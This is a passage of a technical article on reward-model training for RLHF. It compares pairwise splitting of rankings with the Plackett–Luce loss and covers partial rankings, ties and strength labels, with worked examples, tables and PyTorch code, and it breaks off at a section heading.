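Other evidence also suggests that reward models perform worse when trained on repeated data, which supports part of the explanation. *Command A* reports that Cohere's reward models memorised their training data so heavily that performance collapsed on a second epoch. Cohere therefore trained in two stages on different data, starting with one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality samples. Lambert says that training for a single epoch is the most common practice and is meant to avoid overfitting.

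*Poolwise* (2026), a study of using reward models to select responses across prompts, provides weaker evidence. In 24 trials of settings for a Bradley–Terry reward model, with either one or two epochs, the best trial used one epoch and reached 74.4% accuracy on held-out pairs. For a model trained by regression on the same pairs, the best trial used two epochs and reached 71.8%. The trials also varied the learning rate, batch size and other settings, so they don't show that a second epoch would have greatly reduced the Bradley–Terry model's accuracy. Repeated epochs are also an imperfect guide to the effect of shuffling pairs, because each epoch repeats exactly the same comparisons.

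Developers can miss the overfitting from shuffled pairs if they shuffle all the pairs before setting some aside for validation. If they set aside a tenth, most rankings of nine responses will have pairs in both the training and validation sets, and a reward model that has memorised A as a good response will get A's validation pairs right too. Ouyang and colleagues avoided this by putting all of a user's prompts in the same set, and *Poolwise* kept pairs with the same opening message together.

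### Code that expects pairs

According to Lambert, developers typically put all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch. The simpler sample code in Lambert's book takes a batch of preferred responses and a matching batch of rejected ones, scores both and averages the losses over the pairs. A response that appears in three pairs is scored three times. Lambert notes that the loss is easy to write and that most of the work is in loading the data, which is also where grouping would have to happen.

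Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) likewise trained on separate pairs in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, a reproduction of an earlier OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts. They trained for one epoch on 92,858 comparisons, in batches of 64. Larger reward models reached higher validation accuracy, as in the original project. The results show that separate pairs can produce working reward models, but they don't test splitting long rankings, because the original project's labelers compared two summaries at a time.

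Grouping makes no difference when each prompt has only one pair, and some popular datasets come close to that. *Poolwise* used 6,667 pairs from 6,089 conversations. The risk arises when a developer splits longer rankings into pairs and feeds them to code written for single comparisons, which usually shuffles them by default. The simplest safeguard is to keep one pair per prompt, but with seven responses this discards 20 of the 21 pairs. Keeping only the six pairs of neighbours would limit each response to two updates, but it would change the loss. In the worked example, A and D would no longer be compared directly. A data loader that keeps each ranking together preserves all 21 pairs and cuts the number of passes from 42 to 7.

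## The probability of a whole ranking: the Plackett–Luce loss

Pairwise splitting multiplies the probabilities of the pairs in a ranking as if each pair had come from a separate judgment. Six separate judgments on four responses have 64 possible outcomes, but only 24 of those are rankings. The other 40 contain a contradiction, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If all four scores are equal, splitting therefore gives the 24 rankings a combined probability of 37.5% and the contradictory outcomes the other 62.5%. The Plackett–Luce loss comes from a model in which the probabilities of the 24 rankings add up to 100%.

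### Luce's choice axiom

The Plackett–Luce model builds on the choice axiom, a rule about picking one item from a set that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Under this axiom, how often people pick one item relative to another does not depend on which other items are available. If annotators who see only A and B pick A twice as often as B, they should still do so when C and D are added, although they will pick A and B less often.

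Write $P_S(i)$ for the probability that someone picks item $i$ from the set $S$, and let $C$ be the complete set of items. The axiom then says

$$P_S(i)=\frac{P_C(i)}{\sum_{j\in S}P_C(j)}.$$

Removing items from the list only rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. If we call $P_C(i)$ the strength $p_i$ of item $i$, the probability of picking an item from any set is its strength divided by the total strength of the set. For two items this is $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$, the Bradley–Terry model. Luce proved that the strengths are unique only up to a common factor, so doubling all of them changes no prediction, as Yellott (1977) recounts in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*.

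People break the axiom in some situations, for instance when two items on the list are nearly identical.

### From one choice to a full ranking

The choice axiom covers a single pick. Luce extended it to rankings with a ranking postulate, which says that people pick the best item, then the best of those that remain, and so on, choosing at each step as if the remaining items were the whole list. *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking* (Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen, 2020) notes that the axiom and the postulate together imply the Plackett–Luce model. It also shows that the model can be derived from a different assumption, called independence from the past. In a list of four, this means that knowing an annotator put A first and B second gives no information about how they will order C and D.

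The model is also named after the statistician R. L. Plackett. In *The Analysis of Permutations*, Plackett (1975) defined a probability distribution over all the orders of $r$ objects and applied it to election data, among other things. Its most general form has up to $r!-1$ parameters, which is 362,879 for nine objects, but the model that reward-model developers use needs only one strength per object. The idea predates both Plackett and Luce's work on it. Csiszár (2010), in *EM algorithms for permutation models*, lists a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo among its origins.

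Number the responses to a prompt from 1 to $K$ in the annotator's order, best first, and write each strength as the exponential of a score, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The probability of the ranking is

$$P(1\succ 2\succ\dots\succ K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r_j}}.$$

Each factor is a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing each by their total. The first softmax covers all $K$ responses, the second covers the $K-1$ that remain after the first pick, and so on. The product stops at $K-1$ because only one response is left for the final pick. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses this formula to model how labelers rank responses.

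The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$L_{\text{PL}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Big(\log\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r_j}-r_k\Big).$$

Each term is the cross-entropy loss of a classifier that picks the best of the remaining responses. Language models are trained with the same kind of loss to predict the next token, where the options are the tokens in the vocabulary instead of responses. Search engine researchers call the full sum ListMLE.

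### The worked example again

In the earlier example, the annotator ranks the responses A, B, C, D and the reward model scores them 2, 0, 1 and −1.

| Stage | Responses left | Annotator's pick | Probability of that pick | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A | 0.644 | 0.440 |
| 2 | B, C, D | B | 0.245 | 1.408 |
| 3 | C, D | C | 0.881 | 0.127 |

In the first stage, for example, the exponentials of the four scores are 7.39, 1, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to 11.48, so A's share is 7.39/11.48. The three losses add up to 1.975, so the model gives the annotator's ranking a probability of $e^{-1.975}$, or 0.139. The most likely order under the model is A, C, B, D, with a probability of 0.313. A model that scored all four responses equally would give every order a probability of 1/24, and its loss would be 3.18.

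The second stage accounts for 71% of the loss, because that is where the annotator preferred B and the model preferred C. Under pairwise splitting, the pair B–C accounted for 59%.

### Sorting noisy scores

We can get the same probabilities by adding an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution to each response's score and sorting the responses from highest total to lowest. The Gumbel distribution has the cumulative distribution function $F(g)=\exp(-e^{-g})$, and a program can draw from it by computing $-\log(-\log u)$ for a number $u$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

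To see why this works, note that a Gumbel number is $-\log E$, where $E$ is an exponential waiting time with a mean of 1. The noisy score of response $i$ is then

$$r_i+G_i=-\log\frac{E_i}{e^{r_i}},$$

so sorting the noisy scores from high to low is the same as sorting the times $E_i/e^{r_i}$ from short to long. Think of each response as a bus that arrives at random, at an average rate of $e^{r_i}$ per hour. The chance that a given bus arrives first is its rate divided by the total rate, which is the softmax over all the responses. Exponential waiting times also have no memory: after the first bus has come, the time still to wait for each of the others has the same distribution as it had at the start. Second place is therefore a fresh race among the remaining responses, just as the ranking postulate requires.

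The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, before the choice axiom existed, that people compare noisy impressions, and he assumed that the noise was normally distributed. According to Yellott, Eric Holman and Anthony Marley later showed that Gumbel noise gives the choice axiom exactly. Yellott then proved that when people choose among three items as well as two, only Gumbel noise gives the axiom, provided that the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item. With pairs alone, several distributions fit equally well. Moving from pairs to rankings therefore adds an assumption about annotators that can't be tested with pairs.

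Yellott also found a more intuitive reason to single out Gumbel noise. Suppose a host offers someone a choice of a cup of coffee, a cup of tea or a glass of milk, and then offers ten identical copies of each instead. The chance that the person takes coffee should presumably stay the same. Among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only Gumbel noise guarantees this.

In the noisy-score picture, each response gets one draw of noise, so a bad draw for A lowers it relative to every other response at once. Pairwise splitting ignores this dependence and treats each pair as if A's noise were drawn again. A single draw is closer to what happens when one person ranks a list, because an annotator who misreads A will misjudge it in every pair.

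### What carries over from Bradley–Terry

With two responses, the product has a single factor, $e^{r_1}/(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2})$, and the Plackett–Luce loss is the same as the Bradley–Terry loss. Developers who only have pairs therefore don't need to choose between the two losses.

Pairs inside a longer ranking follow Bradley–Terry too. Response $i$ ends up above response $j$ exactly when its noisy score is higher, whatever happens to the others, and the difference between two independent Gumbel numbers follows the logistic distribution. Hence

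$$P(i \text{ ranked above } j)=P(G_j-G_i<r_i-r_j)=\sigma(r_i-r_j).$$

In the worked example, the model gives C a 73% probability of ranking above B, regardless of the scores of A and D. Pairwise splitting therefore uses the right probability for each pair but wrongly treats the pairs as independent.

The same reasoning works for larger subsets. If some responses are removed from a ranking, the order of the rest still follows the Plackett–Luce model with the same scores. A developer who can't fit a ranking of nine in memory can therefore split it into a list of five and a list of four and apply the loss to each. This loses only the information about how responses in one list compare with those in the other. However, the developer has to choose the split without looking at the ranking. If the list of five contains the top five responses because they ranked highest, their order no longer follows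 the plain formula.

The loss is also convex in the scores, so every local minimum is global. Each stage is a log-sum-exp, which is convex, minus a single score, and a sum of convex functions is convex. The Bradley–Terry loss is convex for the same reason. Neither loss is convex in the weights of a deep network, but if only the last linear layer is trained, the scores are linear in the trained weights and both losses are convex in those weights. Zhu and colleagues analyse this simplified case.

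Although the loss is convex, it may not reach its minimum at any finite scores. With a single ranking, a network can always reduce the loss by moving the scores further apart in the right order. Contradictory rankings of similar responses, early stopping and penalties on large scores all limit how far apart the scores move.

### Does a ranking set an absolute scale?

As with pairs, adding a constant $c$ to all the scores for a prompt leaves the probability unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by $e^c$.

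Adding the same constant to the rewards of all the ranked responses does not change the Plackett–Luce loss, as *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) states. Zhu and colleagues require the parameters of their reward model to sum to zero, because otherwise the data could not identify them. In a recent survey, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) lists better calibration as an advantage of listwise training, arguing that Bradley–Terry models learn only differences in reward while listwise models "learn absolute reward scale". If "absolute" means that a score of 4 has a fixed meaning, this claim is false for the Plackett–Luce loss, which the survey goes on to recommend.

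"Scale" could also refer to the size of the gaps between scores. Doubling the scores in the example lowers the ranking's probability from 0.139 to 0.100, so rankings contain information about the size of the gaps. Pairs also contain this information, though longer rankings may help to estimate the gaps more precisely.

A single ranking does not record how much better the first response is than the third, although Roitman also writes that a ranking captures this. The reward model can only infer the size of the gap from how consistently annotators prefer responses like A to responses like C. The trained model scores each response separately, although the survey suggests that it processes all the responses together. Only the loss combines the scores, so developers can use a reward model trained with the K-wise loss much like any other, as Lambert notes.

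Developers who want a fixed zero have to add it from outside the ranking. *ResponseRank*, for example, adds a virtual item with a score of 0 to each of its lists, although these lists rank comparisons by strength of preference instead of ranking individual responses.

### The gradient, stage by stage

At stage $k$, let $q_k(i)$ be the softmax probability of response $i$ among those that remain. The derivative of that stage's loss is

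$$\frac{\partial L_k}{\partial r_i}=q_k(i)-\mathbb{1}[i=k],$$

where the last term is 1 for the response the annotator picked and 0 for the others. Training raises the score of the picked response by an amount proportional to $1-q_k(k)$, the probability that the model had given to all the other picks. It lowers the scores of the others in proportion to how likely the model thought they were. Responses that the annotator has already placed get no gradient.

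The table gives the derivatives for the worked example, alongside those of the summed pair losses. A negative number means training raises the score.

| Response | Score | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Plackett–Luce total | Pairwise total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −0.356 | | | −0.356 | −0.436 |
| B | 0 | +0.087 | −0.755 | | −0.668 | −0.881 |
| C | 1 | +0.237 | +0.665 | −0.119 | +0.783 | +0.881 |
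| D | −1 | +0.032 | +0.090 | +0.119 | +0.241 | +0.436 |

The two losses push every score in the same direction here, but they divide the push differently. Of the total downward push on C and D, 76% goes to C under Plackett–Luce and 67% under pairwise splitting. The softmax gives D a low probability in the first two stages, so D receives little of the downward push that results from B's low score. Pairwise splitting compares D with A and with B separately, and D receives all of the downward push in each pair.

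The two losses differ more in how strongly they can push the score of a single response. Under pairwise splitting, the response in place $i$ has $K-i$ pairs that can push its score up and $i-1$ that can push it down, each with strength at most 1. Under Plackett–Luce, up to $i-1$ stages can push the score down, but only the stage in which the annotator picks the response can push it up. For the best of nine responses, the upward push is at most 8 with splitting and at most 1 with Plackett–Luce. For the worst of nine, the downward push can reach 8 with either loss.

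### Which mistakes cost more

We can see how this affects the loss by keeping the annotator's order A, B, C, D fixed and assigning the scores 2, 1, 0 and −1 to the four responses in different arrangements.

| The reward model's mistake | Scores of A, B, C, D | Pairwise total | Plackett–Luce total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0, −1 | 1.242 | 1.161 |
| Swaps first and second | 1, 2, 0, −1 | 2.242 | 1.923 |
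| Swaps second and third | 2, 0, 1, −1 | 2.242 | 1.975 |
| Swaps third and fourth | 2, 1, −1, 0 | 2.242 | 2.161 |
| Scores the best response lowest | −1, 2, 1, 0 | 7.242 | 4.161 |
| Scores the worst response highest | 1, 0, −1, 2 | 7.242 | 6.659 |

Under pairwise splitting, swapping the scores of two neighbours raises the loss by exactly the gap between them, here 1, wherever they are in the ranking. Under Plackett–Luce, the increase in this example is smallest at the top (0.76) and largest at the bottom (1.00), even though the first stage is the choice of the best response. If the model scores B above A, the loss rises at the first stage but falls at the second, where B's high score now helps. A swap at the bottom has no later stage to offset the increase.

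The last two rows differ much more. Splitting gives the same loss whether the model underrates the best response or overrates the worst, but Plackett–Luce gives a much higher loss for overrating the worst. Underrating A affects only the first stage, because A then leaves the list, while an overrated D stays on the list until the end and lowers the probability of the annotator's pick in all three stages.

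This could be useful in reinforcement learning, which trains the policy to produce responses with high scores. A bad response with a high score therefore probably does more damage than a good response with a low one. Plackett–Luce also gives some protection against annotator mistakes. If an annotator wrongly ranks the worst of nine responses first, eight pairs push its score up with splitting, but only one stage does with Plackett–Luce. Plackett–Luce doesn't protect against the opposite mistake, because an excellent response wrongly ranked last can have its score pushed down in eight stages, just as it can in eight pairs with splitting.

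The asymmetry comes from the assumption that people rank from the top down. If annotators instead picked the worst response first and worked upwards, the figures 4.161 and 6.659 would swap under the analogous model. A finished ranking doesn't show which way the annotator worked.

### Writing the loss in code

Roitman's sample code implements the loss directly, looping over the stages and computing a log-sum-exp for each. It is correct for lists of equal length but doesn't handle the padding a batch needs when prompts have different numbers of responses. The PyTorch version below handles padding and needs no loop.

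```python
import torch

def plackett_luce_loss(scores, order, lengths):
    # scores:  (batch, K) one score per response
    # order:   (batch, K) index of the best response first, padding last
    # lengths: (batch,)   number of real responses, at least 2
    s = scores.float().gather(1, order)
    place = torch.arange(s.size(1), device=s.device)
    padding = place >= lengths[:, None]
    s = s.masked_fill(padding, -1e9)
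    tail = s.flip(1).logcumsumexp(1).flip(1)
    stage_loss = (tail - s).masked_fill(padding, 0.0)
    return (stage_loss.sum(1) / (lengths - 1)).mean()
```

The program first puts the scores in the annotator's order. It then works backwards from the last response, keeping a running log-sum-exp, which gives the logarithm of the denominator at each stage. Subtracting the picked response's score from this logarithm gives the stage's loss. The last real response has a loss of zero because it is the only one left at its stage.

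Computing the exponentials directly can overflow, because $e^{89}$ is already too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. Log-sum-exp routines avoid this by subtracting the largest score first, which is harmless because shifting every score by the same constant doesn't change the loss. The padding gets a score of −1,000,000,000, whose exponential is effectively zero. A score of minus infinity is riskier, because subtracting one infinity from another produces an undefined value that can spread into the gradients.

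The easiest mistake is to pass the function a list of ranks when it needs the order. If the first response came second, the second came third and the third came first, the ranks are 2, 3, 1, but the order, best first, is 3, 1, 2 (2, 0, 1 in PyTorch, which counts from 0). Given ranks, the program runs without an error but trains on the wrong ranking. A test with two responses won't catch this, because ranks and order are then always identical. For the worked example, the function should return 0.658, which is 1.975 divided by three, the number of stages.

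Dividing by the number of stages, as Roitman's code also does, is optional, and the plain negative log-likelihood omits it. Without the division, a model that gives every response the same score starts with a loss of 12.8 on a ranking of nine and 3.2 on a ranking of four. This ratio of about four to one matches the ratio of the information the two rankings can carry. With the division, the losses are 1.6 and 1.06, so longer rankings count only modestly more.

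### Compute

Training a large reward model takes almost the same amount of compute with either loss. In both, the gradient reaches the network through one number per response, so a ranking of nine responses takes nine forward and nine backward passes if the pairs are grouped. The methods for fitting a long ranking into memory also work equally well for both.

Once the responses have been scored, computing either loss takes negligible arithmetic. For nine responses, pairwise splitting evaluates 36 sigmoids, and Plackett–Luce with a running log-sum-exp takes about nine exponentials. By comparison, a reward model with 6 billion parameters needs about 12 billion operations to process a single token, using the usual rule of thumb of two operations per parameter.

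*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), however, cites work by Lee, Yi and Oh in which splitting was more computationally efficient than the Plackett–Luce method on the same rankings and also performed better. A computational advantage is plausible when scoring an item takes little computation and fitting the model takes most of the time. It is very unlikely to carry over to a network with billions of parameters, because both losses require the same passes over the responses.

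The Plackett–Luce loss needs the whole list, so a data loader cannot shuffle pairs from the same list into different batches. This rules out the form of splitting that Ouyang and colleagues blamed for overfitting, but training code written for single comparisons needs changes. According to Lambert, the early Starling models used a K-wise loss based on Plackett–Luce.

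## Labels that name only the best response, stop early, contain ties or carry strength

Many labels are not full rankings. An annotator may name only the best response, rank the top three and stop, or call two responses equally good. The Plackett–Luce model builds a ranking one pick at a time, so the loss can include only the picks the annotator made. Ties need an extra assumption, and so do labels that record how strong a preference is.

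### Stopping after one pick or a few

A top-choice label names the best of $K$ responses and leaves the rest unordered. If the annotator picks response $b$, the loss is the first stage of the Plackett–Luce loss:

$$L_{\text{top}}=\log\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{r_j}-r_b.$$

Ziegler and colleagues used this loss for their labels, which each picked the best of four responses. Their published formula lacks the minus sign, so as written it should be maximised. They trained for one epoch, then shifted and rescaled the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the original language model's outputs. This kept the reward on the same scale throughout training.

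In the worked example, the model scores A, B, C and D at 2, 0, 1 and −1. If the label says only that A is best, the loss is 0.440. The same loss can be written as

$$L_{\text{top}}=-\log\sigma\Big(r_b-\log\sum_{j\neq b}e^{r_j}\Big),$$

which is how Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, write it for training language models directly. This is a Bradley–Terry comparison between A and a single imaginary rival that combines the other three. The rival's score here is 1.41, mostly because of C, so C also receives most of the downward push.

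A choice among four carries at most 2 bits, compared with 4.6 for a full ranking. A top-$m$ ranking lies in between. Its loss keeps the first $m$ stages:

$$L_{\text{top-}m}=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Big(\log\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r_j}-r_k\Big).$$

The inner sum still includes the responses that the annotator never placed. If the annotator ranks A first and B second and then stops, the loss is 0.440 + 1.408 = 1.848. Dropping C and D would leave only the comparison between A and B, with a loss of 0.127, and would not penalize the model for mistakenly scoring C above B.

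### Which pairs can stand in for a ranking

Developers who prefer the Bradley–Terry loss can split partial rankings into pairs, but some selections of pairs give the wrong scores however much data they have. An estimator is called consistent if it converges to the true scores as the number of rankings grows, provided that the assumed model is right. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, worked out which selections are consistent when rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model. The test is whether, among the pairs kept,

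$$\frac{P(i \text{ above } j\mid \text{pair kept})}{P(j \text{ above } i\mid \text{pair kept})}=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_j}}$$

for every two responses. They proved this for a fitting method based on matching averages. The condition is also enough for the Bradley–Terry loss, whose average on a pair is lowest when the predicted odds equal the observed odds.

Pairing the winner with each other response passes, because the pair A–B is kept only when A or B comes first, and A comes first $e^{r_A}/e^{r_B}$ times as often as B. The same argument applies at every later stage of the ranking, so using all the pairs from a full ranking also passes, as does using all the pairs that include at least one of the top $m$ responses. Using only pairs of neighbours in the ranking fails unless all the responses are equally good.

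*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) gives an easily checked form of the rule. If a selection of pairs compares the response in some position with any response below it, it must include that response's comparisons with all the responses below it and weight them equally. Otherwise, whether a pair is kept depends on how the remaining responses were ranked.

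The table shows how large the errors are when annotators rank three responses whose true scores are 1, 0 and −1. It lists the score gaps that a Bradley–Terry model would learn from unlimited rankings.

| Pairs kept | Best to middle | Middle to worst | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| First place against second and third | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Second against third | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
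| Neighbours: first–second and second–third | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| First against second | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| First and second, each against third | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| First against third | 1.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

The column headings refer to the true scores, while the rows refer to places in the annotators' rankings. Every selection gives the right order, but only the first three rows give the right gaps. Discarding the winner and training on the order of the rest preserves the gaps, but discarding the loser and training on the order of the top two distorts them.

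Azari Soufiani and colleagues also used real rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people. They took the Plackett–Luce fit to all the rankings as the truth and estimated it from samples. Estimates from neighbouring pairs did not converge to it and were worse than those from all pairs.

Error also comes from variance. Khetan and Oh note that with few rankings, an inconsistent estimator can have a smaller error than a consistent one because its variance is lower. Reward-model datasets usually have one ranking per prompt, so variance may well matter more than bias. Still, this is a weak reason to choose a biased selection of pairs when using all of them takes almost no extra work.

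### Keeping only the best and the worst

The last row of the table describes a common shortcut. According to Tang and Feng, many academic studies use a reward model to score several responses to each prompt, then keep only the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. This reduces any list to a single pair with a seemingly clear preference.

Call the three responses A, B and C, with scores 1, 0 and −1, and let $p=e^{r}$ be their strengths. A and C form the kept pair only if B comes second, which leaves two possible orders. Under the Plackett–Luce model, their probabilities are

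$$P(A,B,C)=\frac{p_A}{p_A+p_B+p_C}\cdot\frac{p_B}{p_B+p_C},\qquad P(C,B,A)=\frac{p_C}{p_A+p_B+p_C}\cdot\frac{p_B}{p_A+p_B}.$$

Dividing the first by the second gives

$$\frac{p_A}{p_C}\cdot\frac{p_A+p_B}{p_B+p_C}=e^2\cdot\frac{e+1}{1+e^{-1}}=e^2\cdot e=e^3.$$

In an ordinary comparison, A beats C with odds of $e^2$, or 88% of the time. Among the best-and-worst pairs, A beats C with odds of $e^3$, or 95% of the time. A reward model trained on those pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss learns the logarithm of these odds as the reward gap, so it learns a gap of 3 instead of 2.

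The extra factor comes from selection. For C to finish first and A last, the annotator has to misjudge both relative to B, which happens less often than misjudging them relative to each other. The effect grows with the length of the list. With two middle responses scored 0, the log-odds are 3.7, and with seven they are 5.6.

The stretch is uneven. In the example, the gap from A to B grows to 1.8 and the gap from B to C to 1.2, so a policy trained on these rewards would be rewarded more for an improvement from B to A than for an equally large one from C to B. A uniform stretch would do little harm, since developers could compensate by adjusting the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point.

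Fewer of the shortcut's labels are wrong, however. If the training code can take only one pair per prompt, choosing the pair at random keeps the odds at $e^2$ but makes more of the labels wrong. The calculation also assumes that rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model. An automatic scorer that always gives the same response the same score doesn't make the random errors that this model assumes, and the shortcut's main drawback is then that the reward model is rarely trained on close pairs.

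### Dropping, splitting or modelling ties

InstructGPT's developers dropped tied pairs. Another option is to count a tie as half a win for each response, which gives the loss

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(r_B-r_A).$$

This is lowest when the two scores are equal. On average, it has the same effect as having annotators toss a coin when they can't decide.

Statisticians have also extended the Bradley–Terry model to give ties a probability of their own. In the Rao–Kupper model of 1967, a response wins only if it beats the other by more than a threshold:

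$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma(r_A-r_B-\log\theta),$$

with $\theta\ge 1$. The probability left over after both possible wins is the probability of a tie. In the Davidson model of 1970, a tie competes with the two wins as a third option, whose strength is proportional to the geometric mean of the two responses' strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{p_A}{p_A+p_B+\nu\sqrt{p_Ap_B}},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{\nu\sqrt{p_Ap_B}}{p_A+p_B+\nu\sqrt{p_Ap_B}}.$$

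*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out that Davidson's model starts from Luce's choice axiom and so keeps the odds of a win against a loss at $p_A/p_B$. The Rao–Kupper model does not preserve these odds.

This difference decides whether dropping ties is harmless. Take a true gap of 1.5 and set both models so that equally good responses tie a third of the time ($\theta=2$, $\nu=1$). A plain Bradley–Terry model would then learn these gaps:

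| Treatment of ties | If people follow Rao–Kupper | If people follow Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 1.93 | 1.50 |
| Counted as half a win each | 1.36 | 0.99 |

Counting a tie as half a win for each response shrinks the estimated reward gap between them under both the Davidson and Rao–Kupper models. Dropping ties gives the correct gap under Davidson but exaggerates it under Rao–Kupper. Dropping them is therefore a defensible default for a developer without a tie model, though it discards the information that the two responses are close.

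In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) proved that the shrinkage occurs in the Rao–Kupper case and is never more than $\log\frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$. That limit is 0.22 for $\theta=2$ and 1.62 for $\theta=10$. They also trained reward models on simulated labels with known true rewards. Modelling the ties gave more accurate reward gaps than forcing a choice, but the average improvement was only 0.02 to 0.04.

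Their other tests provide weaker evidence about reward models because they trained language models directly, and none used ties marked by people. They had two open-weight language models mark ties among more than 160,000 response pairs from a human preference dataset. One marked 847 ties (about 0.5%) and the other 3,553 (about 2%). Human annotators in Bansal and colleagues' study called 31% of pairs ties. The value of $\theta$ depends on who judges the pairs and what instructions they receive, so it should be fitted to each dataset instead of copied from another.

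### Ties inside a longer list

Suppose an annotator puts A first, ties B with C, and puts D last. If pairwise splitting drops the tied pair, the remaining five pairs compare B with D but not with C, which breaks Khetan and Oh's rule. The sixth row of the earlier table shows the simplest case, where two of three responses tie for first place and the gap from best to worst grows from 2 to 2.6. A tie for last place doesn't cause this problem, because the winner is still compared with each of the others.

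That result applies when the positions of the ties are fixed in advance, for example when annotators must sort responses into tiers of a set size. If annotators tie responses that seem equally good, the bias depends on how they decide when to declare a tie, as it does for pairs.

The Plackett–Luce loss doesn't model ties, but it can handle a tie between B and C by adding the probabilities of the two possible orders. In the worked example, these are 0.139 and 0.313, so the total is 0.452 and the loss is 0.79. This method treats the tie as a missing label rather than as evidence that B and C are similar. The number of orders to add up grows quickly, from 2 for two tied responses to 120 for five.

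A listwise version of Davidson's model uses ties as evidence. At each stage, the annotator may pick either one response or a group of tied responses, and a group's strength is a constant times the geometric mean of its members' strengths. Nine responses form 511 possible groups, counting single responses, and computing their strengths takes negligible time compared with running the network. Published tests of this loss on reward models are hard to find.

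### Labels that record strength

Some annotators say how much better the winner is. Developers have usually modified the Bradley–Terry loss to use these strength labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) describes three modifications. One subtracts a margin from the score gap, for example 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better", so that stronger preferences require larger gaps. Another multiplies the loss by a weight that increases with strength. The third replaces the label with a probability, such as 0.95 or 0.65, which makes the loss lowest at a gap of 2.9 or 0.6. The developer has to choose the margins, weights or probabilities.

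Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn thresholds that divide the gaps into intervals, one for each label, with ties in the middle. A "slightly better" label therefore sets both a lower and an upper limit on the gap, whereas the plain loss keeps falling as the gap grows. With only three labels (win, tie and loss) and thresholds equally far from zero, this is the Rao–Kupper model.

They trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of two datasets with seven levels of preference, and tested the resulting reward models on two benchmarks. The symmetric version of their method had the best average score in 7 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. Its scores averaged 71.1% across all 12, against 69.4% for the weighted loss and 69.1% for the margin. This gain is useful if it holds up, but the order of the methods changed a lot between settings.

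In one comparison, the method made 282 errors, against 433 for the plain Bradley–Terry loss, and the average score gap on the pairs it ranked wrongly was 0.5 instead of 3.8. Training for eight epochs probably exaggerated the difference, since the plain loss can keep widening the gaps on pairs the model has already learned.

### Ranking the comparisons themselves

*ResponseRank* avoids putting any number on strength. It takes several comparisons, sorts them from the strongest preference to the weakest, and applies the Plackett–Luce loss to that order. Each item in the ranking is now a comparison, and its score is the gap $s=r_{\text{winner}}-r_{\text{loser}}$. An anchor with a fixed score of 0 comes last. For $n$ comparisons, strongest first, the loss is

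$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\log\big(1+\sum_{j=i}^{n}e^{s_j}\big)-s_i\Big),$$

where the 1 is the exponential of the anchor's score. Because every comparison ranks above the anchor, the loss pushes every gap to be positive, so the reward model learns who won as well as by how much. With a single comparison, it reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss.

For example, suppose one preference is clear and another slight. If the model gives the clear preference a gap of 1.5 and the slight one a gap of 0.5, the loss is 0.94. If the gaps are swapped, the loss rises to 1.67. The sum of the two Bradley–Terry losses is 0.68 in both cases.

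The comparisons can come from different prompts. Scores aren't comparable across prompts because each prompt has an arbitrary offset, but the gaps are, since subtracting one response's score from the other's cancels that offset.

The strength signal can be anything that rises or falls with the strength of the preference, such as how quickly the annotator answered. Some people answer faster than others, so the method ranks comparisons only within groups where the signal is comparable, such as those from one annotator. It discards ties, although they could serve as very weak preferences.

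In simulations with 50 training comparisons and artificial response times, *ResponseRank* raised accuracy from 76.9% to 80.8% when choices followed the Bradley–Terry model. Under a psychological model with noisier times, the gain was smaller, from 76.3% to 77.7%. It matched the plain loss with 61–83% of the data. Shuffling the response times lowered accuracy to about 67% in both settings. Pooling all annotators into one ranking gave 70–71%, also worse than ignoring the times.

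Results on human preferences for chatbot answers also depended on how preference strength was measured. The experiments used MultiPref and repeated each training run with 30 random seeds. With annotator agreement as the measure, the reward model scored 3.0 percentage points higher than plain Bradley–Terry on RewardBench 2, a benchmark built from different data, and needed about 30% fewer pairs to match plain Bradley–Terry's score. Using the annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" added 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Response times did not help, perhaps because annotators also had to write justifications and fill in other ratings.

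The best signal therefore requires several people to judge each pair. The main comparison is also with a loss that ignores strength, so it doesn't show whether ranking by agreement beats using the share of votes as a soft label. On four simulated control tasks, policies trained with *ResponseRank* rewards also generally did better, but with five runs per setting, many of the differences were within the margin of error.

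## Losses borrowed from search-engine ranking

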